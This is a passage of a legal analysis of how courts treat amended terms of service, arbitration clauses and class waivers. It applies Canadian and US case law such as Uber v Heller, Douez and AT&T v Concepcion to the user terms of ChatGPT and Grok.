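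| How a user refuses | Stop using the site | Stop using the service, or opt out of an arbitration update within 30 days |

The 30-day notice is a clear improvement on Blockbuster's terms. It would also help in Maryland, where the Fourth Circuit said that detailed advance notice restrains a company because the customer can leave before the change takes effect. The terms are weaker where they allow changes without notice. OpenAI could argue that dropping arbitration doesn't harm users, since many of them would rather be in court, and so make that change just by posting it.

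The wording in OpenAI's terms most open to challenge extends arbitration to claims that arose "before these Terms existed", which is close to the opposite of a savings clause. In OpenAI's favor, the phrase brings old claims into arbitration and does not by itself let the company leave it. But a judge who follows *Carey* already treats a contract's silence as permission for retroactive changes, and OpenAI's terms expressly apply new arbitration rules to old disputes.

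OpenAI's best defense is that users can opt out of updates. Suppose the woman with the hospital bill files for arbitration in March, and in April OpenAI announces that it will no longer arbitrate injury claims. If she rejects that update, her earlier terms still apply, so the opt-out functions as a savings clause. A judge could still object that existing disputes should be exempt automatically, or that OpenAI could use its general power to amend the terms to remove the opt-out. For much the same reason, the *Johnson* majority gave little weight to the cardholders' right to close their accounts.

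The clause would probably survive *Harris*, where Blockbuster owed customers no notice and gave them no way to keep the old terms. *Carey* is a more serious threat. OpenAI could remove most of the risk by adding one sentence saying that no update applies to a dispute that arose before it.

X's terms offer users less protection against amendments. According to the court's summary in *Chen v. X Corp.*, X may change the terms, and a user who keeps using the platform after notice accepts the change. 24 Hour Fitness relied on the same combination of notice and continued conduct, and lost. But the main dispute term in X's current contract is a forum clause, and the Texas rulings described above concern promises to arbitrate, so a user would need to persuade a court to extend those rulings to forum clauses.

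The maker of Grok has also changed its position on arbitration. It tried to make Devin Rose, who signed up in March 2025, arbitrate, but by May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, its terms sent "all disputes" to courts in Texas. A user who had wanted to arbitrate would have had reason to question whether the original promise bound the company.

### Recent fights over X's amended terms

A company with a valid power to amend its terms can still fail to bind a particular user to a particular update. Most of the recent litigation involving X and Grok has arisen from this narrower problem.

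X's terms used to require lawsuits to be filed in California. New terms effective on 15 November 2024 required them to be filed in Texas, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024). X had just moved its headquarters to Bastrop, near Austin, but the courts it chose are far from there. Goldman called this "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026).

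KQED reported on a proposed class action by four people who say Grok generated sexualized images of them without their consent. Three of them use X. One, an Ohio woman, posted a photo on 1 January 2026 and says Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas. It said the three users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms and had kept using their accounts through June, which the terms treat as consent.

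The plaintiffs objected that the company had revised the terms during the lawsuit and had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens. One plaintiff's argument is especially strong because he opened his account in March 2009, when the terms contained no clause binding users to future revisions. If his original contract gave the company no power to amend it, the company would need his agreement to a new one, and a click on "Got it" is weak evidence that he agreed.

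Pitts refused to transfer or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A judge can refuse a transfer on grounds unrelated to amended terms. For example, the fourth plaintiff is not alleged to use X. The refusal alone therefore doesn't establish a general rule against amending terms during a lawsuit.

A New York federal judge viewed the same button more favorably. Chen, who represented himself, sued X for terminating his account. X added the Texas forum clause after he signed up, in an update that a pop-up announced on 21 October 2024. On 15 October 2026 the judge held that the pop-up had reasonably communicated the new terms, and sent the case to Texas.

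Goldman shows that pop-up to his students as a bad example, because it doesn't state that "Got it" means "I agree". The Ninth Circuit's test for sign-up screens requires such a statement, so a California judge who applied the test to updates could well disagree with the *Chen* ruling.

But X has also been winning transfers in California. In October 2025 a judge there sent an antitrust suit by Eliza Labs, a developer of AI agents, to Texas after finding that the forum would not be gravely inconvenient, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The Northern District of California's *Trupia v. X Corp* (2026) followed a similar ruling from November 2025, though the plaintiff hadn't opposed the transfer. xAI told Pitts that three judges in his district had enforced the clause.

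The company has also used its forum clause to sue a user. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had made explicit images of her and spread them on X. X.AI then sued her in Texas, claiming she had broken the terms of service by filing in New York. St. Clair called this "jurisdictional bullying" when she asked the Texas court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026).

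Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported that the company urged the court in August to let the suit proceed. Judge Reed O'Connor issued a ruling on 20 October. Under X.AI's theory, a user who accepted the update by clicking "Got it" and later sued in her home state could have to defend a second lawsuit in Texas, in addition to any dispute over where her own claim belongs.

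## Unconscionability and Uber v Heller

*Unconscionability*, the argument the judge in *Harris* left undecided, lets a court refuse to enforce an unfair term imposed on a weaker party. A court can do this even if the company fully intends to honor the term.

In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), a well-known recent use of the doctrine against an online contract, eight of nine judges on the Supreme Court of Canada refused to make a Toronto food courier arbitrate against Uber under a clause that named Amsterdam as the place of arbitration. The decision doesn't bind American judges, who have their own version of the doctrine and must also apply the Federal Arbitration Act. But it sets out the argument more fully than most decisions do, and later Canadian cases show how far the argument extends.

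### A courier and a US$14,500 fee

David Heller delivered restaurant meals through Uber's app. He worked 40 to 50 hours a week and earned $400 to $600 Canadian a week, or $20,800 to $31,200 a year before taxes and expenses. When a driver first logged on, the app displayed a contract of around 14 pages, and the driver had to click "I agree" twice. The contract was with Uber subsidiaries that had offices in Amsterdam.

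Dutch law governed the contract, which required mediation of any dispute and, if that failed within 60 days, arbitration in Amsterdam. Both stages followed the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organization that handles large commercial disputes. Starting the process cost about US$14,500 (roughly $19,000 Canadian), excluding lawyers and travel, which was between 61 and 91 percent of Heller's gross annual earnings. The contract did not mention the fee, and Uber had not attached the ICC's rules.

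In 2017 Heller filed a proposed class action for $400 million, arguing that Uber's drivers were employees with rights under Ontario's employment law. Uber asked for a stay, an order that halts a lawsuit so arbitration can proceed. A trial judge granted the stay, the Ontario Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal on 26 June 2020.

### Why a court decided the question

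Canadian judges normally leave a challenge to an arbitration clause to the arbitrator. Under a 2007 ruling involving Dell, a judge decides the challenge only if it is purely about law, or if the facts are undisputed or plain from the documents. The rule exists partly to stop people from using the courts to delay arbitration.

Under that rule, Heller would have had to pay the fee before he could tell the arbitrator it was unlawful. Justices Rosalie Abella and Malcolm Rowe, who wrote for seven judges, called the fees "a brick wall" and created an exception. A judge should now decide a genuine challenge if there is a real prospect that the arbitrator would never hear it, for example because the fees are too high for the claim or the claimant can't reasonably reach the place of arbitration.

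The exception also weakens the drafting tactic of choosing foreign law. That choice can turn a question about fairness into one about what the foreign law provides, which requires evidence, and under the Dell rule a dispute over evidence goes to the arbitrator. The majority acknowledged that if Uber had offered evidence of Dutch law, the Dell rule would have required them to send Heller's challenge to the arbitrator. Neither side had offered any, so they applied Ontario law. OpenAI's terms choose California law, so the same issue could arise for a Canadian ChatGPT user.

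### The two-part test

The majority asked whether the parties had unequal bargaining power and whether that led to an improvident bargain. A bargain is *improvident* if it unduly benefits the stronger side or unduly harms the weaker one.

Bargaining power is unequal when one side can't adequately protect its interests while making the contract. Abella and Rowe described two common situations. In one, a person is so desperate that they would accept almost any terms, like a ship's captain stranded at sea who agrees to an extortionate price for rescue. In the other, only one side can realistically understand what the terms mean, perhaps because the document is dense.

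The test for whether a bargain is improvident depends on why the weaker party was vulnerable. If she was desperate, the judge looks mainly at whether the stronger party gained too much, for instance by charging far above the market price. If she didn't understand an important term, the judge asks whether the term defeats her reasonable expectations or unfairly surprises her. Disputes over online terms usually involve this second situation.

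Either way, the judge assesses the bargain as of the day the parties made it. A contract that was fair then does not become unconscionable because it later works out badly.

Uber had proposed a much stricter test. Heller would have had to prove gross unfairness, a lack of independent advice, an overwhelming imbalance in bargaining power caused by something like illiteracy or senility, and that the company knowingly took advantage of it. The majority rejected this test and was especially firm in rejecting the knowledge requirement. A company that offers everyone the same contract doesn't deal with each person individually, so requiring knowing exploitation would exclude most contracts of adhesion from the doctrine.

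The majority easily found the arbitration agreement unconscionable. Heller could not negotiate it, and Uber was far more sophisticated. Even if he had read every page, the passing mention of ICC rules would not have warned him of a US$14,500 fee. The fee was also out of proportion to any award a driver was likely to win. Uber conceded that the hearing could take place in Ontario, but the contract gave drivers the impression that they had to go to Amsterdam, and a driver could raise the location with the arbitrator only after paying. The Supreme Court of Canada's own summary, *Case in Brief* (2020), describes the agreement as "so unfair it was invalid".

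The flaw in the clause was that it made any remedy too expensive to pursue. The majority did not strike down a class waiver as such. The clause, as they quoted it, doesn't mention class actions, and their reasoning would also have protected a driver suing alone.

### Brown's public policy route and Côté's dissent

Justice Russell Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but thought unconscionability was the wrong basis for that conclusion. He relied on public policy, an older ground on which courts refuse to enforce contracts that shut someone out of any legal resolution. To decide whether the clause caused "undue hardship", he compared the cost of a claim with the disputes the contract was likely to produce. He also considered whether anyone had tried to tailor the process to the parties, and their bargaining positions.

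All of these counted against Uber. Heller gave evidence that a typical claim would be for less than $100 in unpaid fees. The ICC's rules have a fast track for smaller disputes, defined as those under US$2 million. At the hearing, Uber's lawyer would not concede that an up-front fee of $10 billion would necessarily block a claim. Brown concluded that Heller had in effect signed an agreement not to arbitrate.

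The two routes could lead to different results for a company that discloses its fees. Brown objected that, on the majority's reasoning, Uber might have saved the clause by printing the US$14,500 figure in the contract. Disclosing a fee that drivers can't pay makes no difference under his own approach. The majority might have disagreed with his objection, since they also thought no reasonable person who understood the clause would have agreed to it.

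Justice Suzanne Côté dissented and would have sent the case to arbitration on the condition that Uber advance the fees. In her view, the "place" of arbitration only determines which country's arbitration law applies, and the hearing itself could be in Ontario or by video. She thought adults should expect any way of settling a dispute to cost money. She did not see Heller as helpless, since he had made more than 300 complaints through Uber's free internal system and Uber had resolved most of them within 48 hours. She also found it absurd to judge the fee against small hypothetical claims when the lawsuit was for $400 million.

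Her solution would have worked for Heller, who had lawyers and had reached the country's highest court, but it would have done less for a driver with a $100 claim who read the clause, looked up the fee and gave up. Brown objected that the condition rewrote the contract, because it would make Uber pay for every driver in the same financial position, which neither side had intended.

### Two consumer clauses that survived

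Before *Uber v Heller* reached the Supreme Court, a student comment in the Saskatchewan Law Review, *Unconscionability of Mandatory Arbitration in Contracts of Adhesion*, suggested that courts might be starting to favor arbitration less. The shift has been limited in British Columbia, where on 4 August 2023 the province's highest court upheld two consumer arbitration clauses that included class waivers.

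*Petty v. Niantic Inc* (2023), a decision of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, concerned the mobile game *Pokémon Go*. Sharise Petty had spent about $450 on the game and David Stasch about $2,116, partly on "loot boxes", which give players a chance at virtual prizes. They argued that the loot boxes were illegal gambling and proposed a class action against several Warner Bros. companies and Niantic, the game's developer.

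Niantic's clause was far less onerous than Uber's. Players could opt out within 30 days or go to small claims court. Arbitration would take place in the player's own country, and mostly on paper for claims up to $10,000. Filing cost US$200, and Niantic would pay the fees for claims up to $75,000 unless the claims were frivolous. It would also pay the legal fees of a player who won, and would not seek its own from a player who lost.

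The appeal judges accepted that the players had less bargaining power, but noted that nobody depends on a video game the way a worker depends on a job, and that the players could have understood the clause. The trial judge had found that legal expenses would "almost certainly exceed" what the two players were claiming, but he thought the promises to pay fees made up for this. The appeal judges let that finding stand.

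This is the weakest part of the decision. Petty and Stasch swore that they could not afford lawyers for individual claims, and a promise to repay legal fees after a win doesn't help someone who can't hire a lawyer. A player could arbitrate without a lawyer, but the case raised a novel question of gambling law, which would be hard to argue alone. The decision makes more sense if the test is whether the process is open to the user, rather than whether using it would be worth the money.

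In the companion case, *Williams v. Amazon.com Inc* (2023), decided by the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, a customer alleged that Amazon had raised prices by suppressing competition among booksellers. Amazon's clause had no opt-out, but it let customers sue in small claims court or have hearings by telephone, in writing or near their homes, and Amazon reimbursed the fees for most claims under $10,000. The judges upheld the clause, though they acknowledged that the class waiver took away an important tool for pursuing small claims. Nothing in the province's arbitration statute preserves a right to bring a class action, according to the law firm BLG's review *Top 10 commercial decisions of 2023* (2024).

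A week earlier, the Federal Court of Appeal had also sent a proposed consumer class action against Amazon to arbitration, according to Blakes' *Appeal Courts Stay the Course on Arbitration Clauses*. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in *Williams* on 16 May 2024. It also declined to hear one in *Petty* that day, the Commercial Litigation Blog reports. Declining to hear an appeal leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the Court agrees with its reasoning.

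The lawsuits in both cases could continue in part, because the Supreme Court had earlier ruled that arbitration clauses could not block some claims under British Columbia's consumer protection statute.

### Two clauses that failed

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia had struck down a class waiver in *Pearce v. 4 Pillars Consulting Group* (2021). The company advised people struggling with debt, and its contract barred them from class actions. In *Petty*, the court treated the gamers differently because the clients in *Pearce* were much more vulnerable and their waiver had no connection to arbitration, which the legislature has chosen to support.

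If OpenAI's class waiver still binds a ChatGPT user who opts out of arbitration, it applies in court, like the waiver in *Pearce*. Grok's class waiver also applies in court. A British Columbia judge would have less reason to defer to either waiver than to one inside a working arbitration clause, though a user who isn't in financial trouble would have a weaker case than the debtors in *Pearce*.

*Lochan v. Binance* (2024) resembled *Heller* more closely. Customers of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, brought a proposed class action over investments it had sold them. Binance's terms required arbitration in Hong Kong, but the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause. As in *Heller*, ordinary people would have had to pursue comparatively small claims through a distant and expensive process. *Heller* can therefore protect consumers as well as workers, at least against clauses this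 harsh.

### Does Heller make standard contracts uncertain?

Brown warned that the majority had opened every standard contract to review for reasonableness. He argued that nearly everyone who signs one lacks the power to negotiate, so the first half of the test would exclude almost nobody, and that the second half depends on a judge's sense of fairness. Côté feared that people would enjoy a contract's benefits and then plead confusion about their obligations. She also doubted that any drafter could predict the fees for every possible arbitration. *Heller v Uber in the SCC*, from the law firm Lerners, similarly complains that companies got little guidance on how to avoid the same result.

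The majority's reasoning contains some tension. The Harvard Law Review's *Contract Law Recent Case* (2021) notes that the majority relied on Heller's inability to negotiate while insisting that a standard contract does not, by itself, prove unequal bargaining power. The majority did not specify how much more a claimant has to show.

Supporters see the breadth as a strength. In *Supreme Court Rules in Favour of Contractual Fairness and Access to Justice*, CIPPIC, a public-interest clinic that took part in the case, expects the ruling to make standard contracts fairer. The majority hoped for the same result. A company that wants certainty can explain its harsh terms clearly, or make them less harsh.

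Later cases address part of the criticism. An article in The Advocate, a magazine for British Columbia lawyers, argues that they have made the doctrine's limits clearer, and offers the trial ruling in *Petty* as a guide for drafters. Courts refused to enforce Uber's and Binance's clauses but enforced Niantic's and Amazon's. Companies can learn from these cases to keep arbitration fees low, hold hearings near the user or remotely, and leave small claims court open.

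But some uncertainty remains, because the appeal judges in *Petty* and *Williams* asked only whether the trial judge had made a "palpable and overriding error", and found none. Another trial judge could give more weight to the cost of lawyers and strike down a similar clause, and that decision might also survive an appeal.

### The argument applied to ChatGPT

OpenAI has separate terms for Europe but apparently none for Canada, so a Canadian most likely accepts the same arbitration clause as an American. The case against that clause, modeled on *Heller*, would go like this:

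1. The user cannot negotiate the terms.
2. She cannot be expected to appreciate what the arbitration clause would mean for her.
3. The clause gives OpenAI an undue advantage, or puts her at an undue disadvantage.
4. The clause is therefore void.

Suppose the woman who took a painkiller on a chatbot's advice lives in Vancouver. Public insurance would cover most of her hospital care, so she would sue over lost wages and pain. British Columbia is a useful test of the argument because several other provinces restrict arbitration clauses in consumer contracts by statute.

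She can't negotiate with OpenAI, but that alone wouldn't be enough, just as it wasn't for Petty. A judge would ask how much she needed the product, and OpenAI could reply that she had alternatives. Two of them, Claude and Gemini, don't appear to require arbitration.

Some people come to rely heavily on a chatbot or confide in it, and Canadian judges treat dependence and relationships of trust as sources of unequal power. But judges apply the unconscionability test as of the day the user accepted the terms, when she had probably barely used the product. She might have a stronger case if she had accepted an updated version after a year of daily conversations, since a judge could treat the update as a new contract. That argument seems untested.

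It is less clear whether she could appreciate the clause's effect. OpenAI's terms describe the process in some detail, but she would have to look up the cost in the fee schedule of NAM, the arbitration organization. Heller would have had to do the same for the ICC's fees. In *Petty*, it was enough that the contract identified a website with the rules, but that contract also stated who would pay the fees.

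The claim of undue disadvantage is the hardest to make out, as a comparison with the Canadian cases suggests.

| | Uber | Niantic | Amazon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting | About US$14,500 | US$200; company pays fees on claims up to $75,000 | Company reimburses fees on claims under $10,000 | Depends on NAM's fee schedule |
| Hearing | Amsterdam named as the place | User's own country; usually on paper up to $10,000 | By phone, in writing or near the user's home | By video if possible |
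| Small claims court | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out | None mentioned | 30 days | None | 30 days |
| Result in Canada | Invalid | Upheld | Upheld | No ruling known |

OpenAI's clause looks like Niantic's on everything except cost. The small claims exception is more useful to her than it was to the gamers. The trial judge in *Williams* read the same exception in Amazon's terms as referring to British Columbia's small claims court, which can hear claims in the tens of thousands of dollars, so she might be able to bring her whole case there, close to home. The opt-out is less useful in practice, but the judges in *Petty* still counted it in Niantic's favor because courts assess unconscionability as of the day the contract was made.

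The remaining issue is the fee. If NAM charged her about US$200, as in *Petty*, she would pay half a percent of a US$40,000 claim to start arbitration, compared with 36 percent at Uber's rate. A user with a $20 billing complaint would have more reason to object to the same fee, although she could still go to small claims court. If a user's share of the fees were several thousand dollars, her case would start to resemble *Heller*.

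She would also need a medical expert and perhaps someone who could explain how the chatbot produced its answer, which could easily cost more than any filing fee. She would have the same expense in court, so it is hard to blame on the arbitration clause. The clause does stop her from sharing such costs with other users in a class action, but the gamers made that argument too and lost.

Unlike the terms in those cases, OpenAI's terms send disputes about whether the arbitration clause is enforceable to the courts of San Francisco, which requires a Canadian who thinks the clause is unfair to challenge it in California. The exception in *Heller* was about arbitrators, but its reasoning would also apply if hiring a California lawyer cost so much that nobody ever decided the challenge. A Vancouver judge could also treat this part of the terms as a forum clause, which is subject to a different test.

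The arbitration clause would probably survive in British Columbia. If it failed, that would not invalidate the rest of her contract. The majority in *Heller* judged the arbitration clause separately, so she would need another argument against the liability cap.

### Grok and the courts of Texas

A Canadian who uses Grok is probably subject to its Texas forum clause. The closest precedent is *Douez v. Facebook*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2017, three years before *Heller*.

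Deborah Douez, who lived in British Columbia, proposed a class action under the province's Privacy Act, alleging that Facebook had used her name and picture in advertisements without her consent. Facebook's terms required her to sue in California, but the court ruled four to three that her case could proceed in British Columbia.

Canadian courts deal with forum clauses in two steps. The company first has to show that the clause is valid and covers the dispute, and the user then has to show "strong cause" for not enforcing it. Three of the four judges who sided with Douez decided the case at the second step. They gave weight to the gross inequality between Facebook and its users and to the importance of privacy rights, which they thought a local court should interpret. They also thought it would be easier for Facebook to produce its records in British Columbia than for Douez to travel to California.

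Abella, the fourth judge, thought the clause itself was unenforceable, partly because it was unconscionable. No other judge joined her on unconscionability in 2017. In *Heller*, Brown complained that his colleagues were following her separate opinion in *Douez* instead of the majority's approach. CIPPIC also links *Heller* to her opinion, but approves. A Canadian who wants to avoid the Texas courts can therefore use either argument.

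A privacy claim like Austin Skaggs's, over the disclosure of Grok queries, would fit *Douez* well if a British Columbian brought it. A claim over sexualized images that Grok made of a user without her consent might fit too. Both involve a large company, a contract of adhesion and a right to control personal information. A Canadian judge would probably keep such a case in Canada.

The outcome is less certain for an injury caused by bad medical advice. The claim wouldn't depend on a special privacy statute, and the three judges gave significant weight to the kind of right at stake. But the user, her doctors and her medical records would all be in Canada, and the imbalance of power would be the same. A court also seems to have little reason to protect someone's photograph more readily than her health.

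Winning that argument might not keep her in a Canadian court, because Grok's terms require arbitration in Tarrant County, Texas, if a judge finds the forum clause unenforceable. Côté's defense of Uber, that the "place" of arbitration need not be where anyone meets, would not help xAI, because its terms fix the location of the hearing. *Heller* would be more useful to her against this clause than against OpenAI's, especially if her claim was worth less than the cost of traveling to Texas.

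## Why US federal law protects class waivers in arbitration clauses

Americans can challenge an arbitration clause as unfair, much as David Heller did against Uber. US courts still accept this argument against high fees, biased arbitrators and one-sided rules. Since 2011, however, they have had to reject it against class waivers in arbitration clauses, because the US Supreme Court reads the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) as protecting those waivers from state law.

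### California's test for unfairness

State law governs unconscionability, and California's version matters most for ChatGPT because OpenAI's terms choose California law. The California Supreme Court worked out how the doctrine applies to arbitration in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000). Justice Carol Corrigan restated the rules for a unanimous court in *Ramirez v. Charter Communications, Inc.* (2024).

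*Procedural* unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract. A judge asks whether the weaker side had a real choice and whether the stronger side buried the term in a long form. *Substantive* unconscionability concerns whether the term itself unreasonably favors the stronger side. A user must show both, but on a sliding scale: the harsher the term, the less procedural unfairness she needs to prove, and vice versa. A contract of adhesion counts as procedurally unfair, but usually only to a low degree. As in Canada, the judge assesses the contract as of the day the parties made it, and a bad bargain alone isn't unconscionable.

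*Armendariz* and *Ramirez*, both employment cases, give an idea of which terms are too harsh. In *Armendariz*, the employer made its workers arbitrate their claims without agreeing to arbitrate its own, and limited the damages they could win. Angelica Ramirez sued the telecommunications company Charter for discrimination, harassment and retaliation after it fired her in 2020. Charter's agreement sent the claims employees usually bring to arbitration but exempted claims that Charter was more likely to bring. It also shortened the time for filing and made employees who unsuccessfully resisted arbitration pay Charter's legal fees for that dispute. Corrigan held all three terms unconscionable but accepted the agreement's limits on pretrial evidence.

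The judge must then decide what to do with the rest of the agreement. Under *Ramirez*, the usual remedy is to delete the bad terms if they are secondary to the agreement's main purpose. If the judge would have to write new terms to make the agreement fair, she must refuse to enforce it. She should also refuse if the defects suggest a systematic effort to give the company a more favorable forum. Corrigan set no maximum number of bad terms, but said that deletion becomes less likely as the number grows. If judges always deleted bad terms, a company could draft an abusive clause knowing that, at worst, a judge would reduce it to a fair one.

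### AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion

The FAA's *saving clause* lets courts refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement on grounds that exist "for the revocation of any contract", such as fraud, duress and unconscionability. (This clause is unrelated to the savings clauses that protect existing disputes when a company amends its terms.) On a plain reading, a state that refuses to enforce unfair terms in any contract can refuse to enforce them in arbitration clauses too.

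In *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005), California's Supreme Court applied unconscionability to class waivers. It held that a waiver was unenforceable under three conditions:

- The waiver was in a consumer contract of adhesion.
- Disputes under the contract would predictably involve small sums.
- The consumer alleged that the company had deliberately cheated large numbers of people out of a little money each.

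Hardly anyone sues alone over such small sums, so the waiver would in practice excuse the company from responsibility for its own fraud. The rule also covered class waivers in contracts without arbitration clauses.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the *Discover Bank* rule for arbitration agreements in *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had bought phone service that AT&T advertised as including free phones, but the company charged them $30.22 in sales tax on the phones' retail value. Their suit became part of a proposed class action, and AT&T asked for individual arbitration. Two lower courts refused because of *Discover Bank*, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

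Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, started with the easier case, in which a state bans the arbitration of some type of claim. The FAA displaces, or *preempts*, such a ban. He held that the FAA can also displace a general doctrine like unconscionability when judges apply it in a way that interferes with arbitration. For example, a state court might hold that any contract denying consumers a jury is unconscionable. That rule would nominally cover every contract, but it would mostly affect arbitration clauses, and an arbitration with a jury is close to a trial.

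Scalia thought requiring class procedures would change arbitration just as fundamentally. An arbitrator would have to decide who belongs to the class, whether the lead claimants represent the others and how to notify absent members. By September 2009, the American Arbitration Association had opened 283 class arbitrations, but none had produced a final award on the merits. The 162 that had finished ended in settlement, withdrawal or dismissal, after a median of 583 days. The association's ordinary consumer cases took an average of six months to reach a decision.

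Scalia also worried about the stakes of class arbitration. Courts can overturn an arbitrator's award for misconduct but generally not for a mistake. A company can accept that risk in a $30 case, but in a class arbitration it could lose tens of thousands of claims at once to an error it can't appeal. Scalia doubted that any business would "bet the company" on those terms.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting for four justices, relied on the text of the statute. California treated class waivers the same way in court and in arbitration, as the words "any contract" seem to require. He also thought Scalia should have compared class arbitration with class actions in court, because under *Discover Bank* a company faced class claims in either setting. The association's figures suggested that class arbitration might be faster. As for the stakes, Breyer pointed out that companies choose to arbitrate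 disputes worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Critics most often repeat Breyer's practical objection that people are unlikely to sue over small sums without a class action. KGG Law's *Supreme Court Decision in Concepcion v. AT&T Another Blow* quotes him asking what "rational lawyer" would have represented the Concepcions for a share of $30.22. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites an example he borrowed from another judge, in which a company cheats 17 million people out of $30 each. Without a class action, the realistic outcome is "zero individual suits".

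Scalia answered that a state can't require a procedure that conflicts with the FAA, even a desirable one. He added that the Concepcions' claim was unlikely to go unresolved. AT&T paid all the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous, and a customer who won more than the company's last offer would get at least $7,500 and double her attorney's fees. KGG Law therefore exaggerates when it says both sides accepted that legitimate claims would fail.

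Breyer's reading fits the statute's wording better. The majority also pointed to the generosity of AT&T's terms, which is little help to people whose contracts are less generous. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees unless a claim is frivolous, but its terms guarantee no minimum award and don't commit it to paying a winning user's lawyer.

The majority left states some room to regulate, for example by requiring companies to highlight class waivers in contracts of adhesion. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority "reluctantly", would have left them less, because he read the saving clause as covering only defects in the making of an agreement, such as fraud or duress. On that reading, a court could never refuse to enforce an arbitration clause on public policy grounds.

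### American Express v. Italian Colors

*Concepcion* was about a conflict between federal and state law. Two years later, the Court considered whether a claim under another federal statute could defeat a class waiver.

A restaurant called Italian Colors and other merchants accused American Express of using its monopoly power to impose excessive card fees, in violation of federal antitrust law. To prove this, they needed an economist's analysis costing at least several hundred thousand dollars. The most any one merchant could win was $38,549, even after antitrust law tripled the damages.

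In *American Exp. v. Italian Colors Restaurant*, the Supreme Court held that a class waiver is enforceable even when arbitrating alone would cost more than the claimant could recover. The vote was five to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Express Co. v. Italian Colors Restaurant*. The merchants had relied on the *effective vindication* rule, under which courts refuse to enforce arbitration clauses that prevent people from using their federal rights. Justice Scalia read the rule narrowly, as covering contracts that forbid someone to assert a federal right, and perhaps fees so high that the claimant can't get a hearing. He reasoned that the merchants still had the right to pursue their claims, even if doing so wasn't worth the expense.

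In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan summed up the U.S. Supreme Court majority's answer to the merchants as "Too darn bad". She objected that a company could now use its monopoly power to impose a contract that leaves its victims with no legal recourse. She thought the effective vindication rule existed to prevent this by blocking arbitration clauses that give a company immunity from potentially valid federal claims.

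The decision rules out an argument that would suit many AI cases, that a class waiver should not be enforced when proving a claim alone would cost more than the claim is worth. Suppose the 5,000 subscribers who each lost about $150 because of a chatbot's wrong answer need an expert, who charges $100,000, to establish why the model gave it. The expert would cost $20 each if they all shared the fee, but a subscriber who arbitrates alone would have to spend more than 600 times what she lost. Even if she had a federal claim, *Italian Colors* would not let a court disregard the class waiver for that reason. The gamers in British Columbia lost on a similar point.

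### What courts can still strike

California courts still refuse to enforce arbitration clauses that are unfair in other ways. *Ramirez* held that this doesn't conflict with the FAA, because Congress wanted arbitration agreements to be as enforceable as other contracts, not more so.

Prohibitive fees are the most obvious example. A US$14,500 charge like Uber's would probably fail in the United States too, since even Scalia left room for challenges to the cost of getting a hearing. *Armendariz* protects workers from any type of expense they wouldn't have in court, but consumers get less protection. Under *Sanchez v. Valencia Holding* (2015), another California Supreme Court decision, a consumer has to show that she can't afford the fees or that they would deter her from bringing her claim. The woman with the $40,000 hospital bill would struggle to show either about a fee of a few hundred dollars.

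Courts also object to one-sided duties, and they may object to OpenAI's terms for this reason. The terms exempt from arbitration any request for a court order to stop abuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property. Either side can use the exemption, but OpenAI is much more likely to need it. *Ramirez* allows such an imbalance if the company has a good business reason, and OpenAI could argue that it needs to stop attacks on its systems quickly. If a judge rejected that reason, deleting the exemption would remove the imbalance, so the judge would probably enforce the rest of the clause.

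Courts can also refuse to enforce an arbitration clause if the arbitrator is biased. In *Hooters v. Phillips* (1999), the Fourth Circuit refused to make a bartender arbitrate her sexual harassment claim because the restaurant chain controlled the list of possible arbitrators. Nearly every company chooses the organization that runs the arbitration, and that alone doesn't invalidate the clause. Grok's terms require the arbitrator to be a retired federal judge, which narrows the choice but doesn't obviously favor either side.

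Finally, a California court may strike a waiver of *public injunctive relief*, meaning a court order that mainly protects the general public, such as an order to stop advertising a chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice. California's Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a contract must leave consumers some forum in which to seek such an order. One person can seek it without a class action, so the objections in *Concepcion* don't apply, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2019 that the FAA does not preempt the rule. Under Thomas's reading of the saving clause, the *McGill* rule would fail because it rests on public policy.

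OpenAI's terms avoid conflict with *McGill* by letting users ask a San Francisco court for a public injunction, though only after they have arbitrated everything else. SpaceXSI drafted Grok's terms less carefully. If a court throws out their forum clause, disputes go to an arbitrator who is not allowed to grant injunctions, so users have nowhere to ask for one, which *McGill* prohibits. The company would reply that its terms choose Texas law, and a Californian would have to persuade the court that California's policy overrides that choice.

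### Delegation clauses

A delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether an arbitration agreement is enforceable, can keep a judge from considering any of these arguments. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), an employee with a discrimination claim argued that his whole arbitration agreement, which included such a clause, was unconscionable. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court treated the delegation clause as a separate arbitration agreement, valid unless the employee challenged it specifically. He had challenged only the agreement as a whole, so the arbitrator had to decide whether it was unconscionable.

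A user who faces a delegation clause must first show that the delegation itself is unfair. Some users have succeeded. In *Pandolfi v. AviaGames, Inc.*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, players sued a mobile game company whose terms sent any dispute over the "enforceability, revocability, or validity" of the arbitration provision to an arbitrator. The judge eventually held that both the delegation clause and the wider arbitration agreement were unconscionable. The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal in August 2025 and agreed with the judge in a nonprecedential opinion. The company asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

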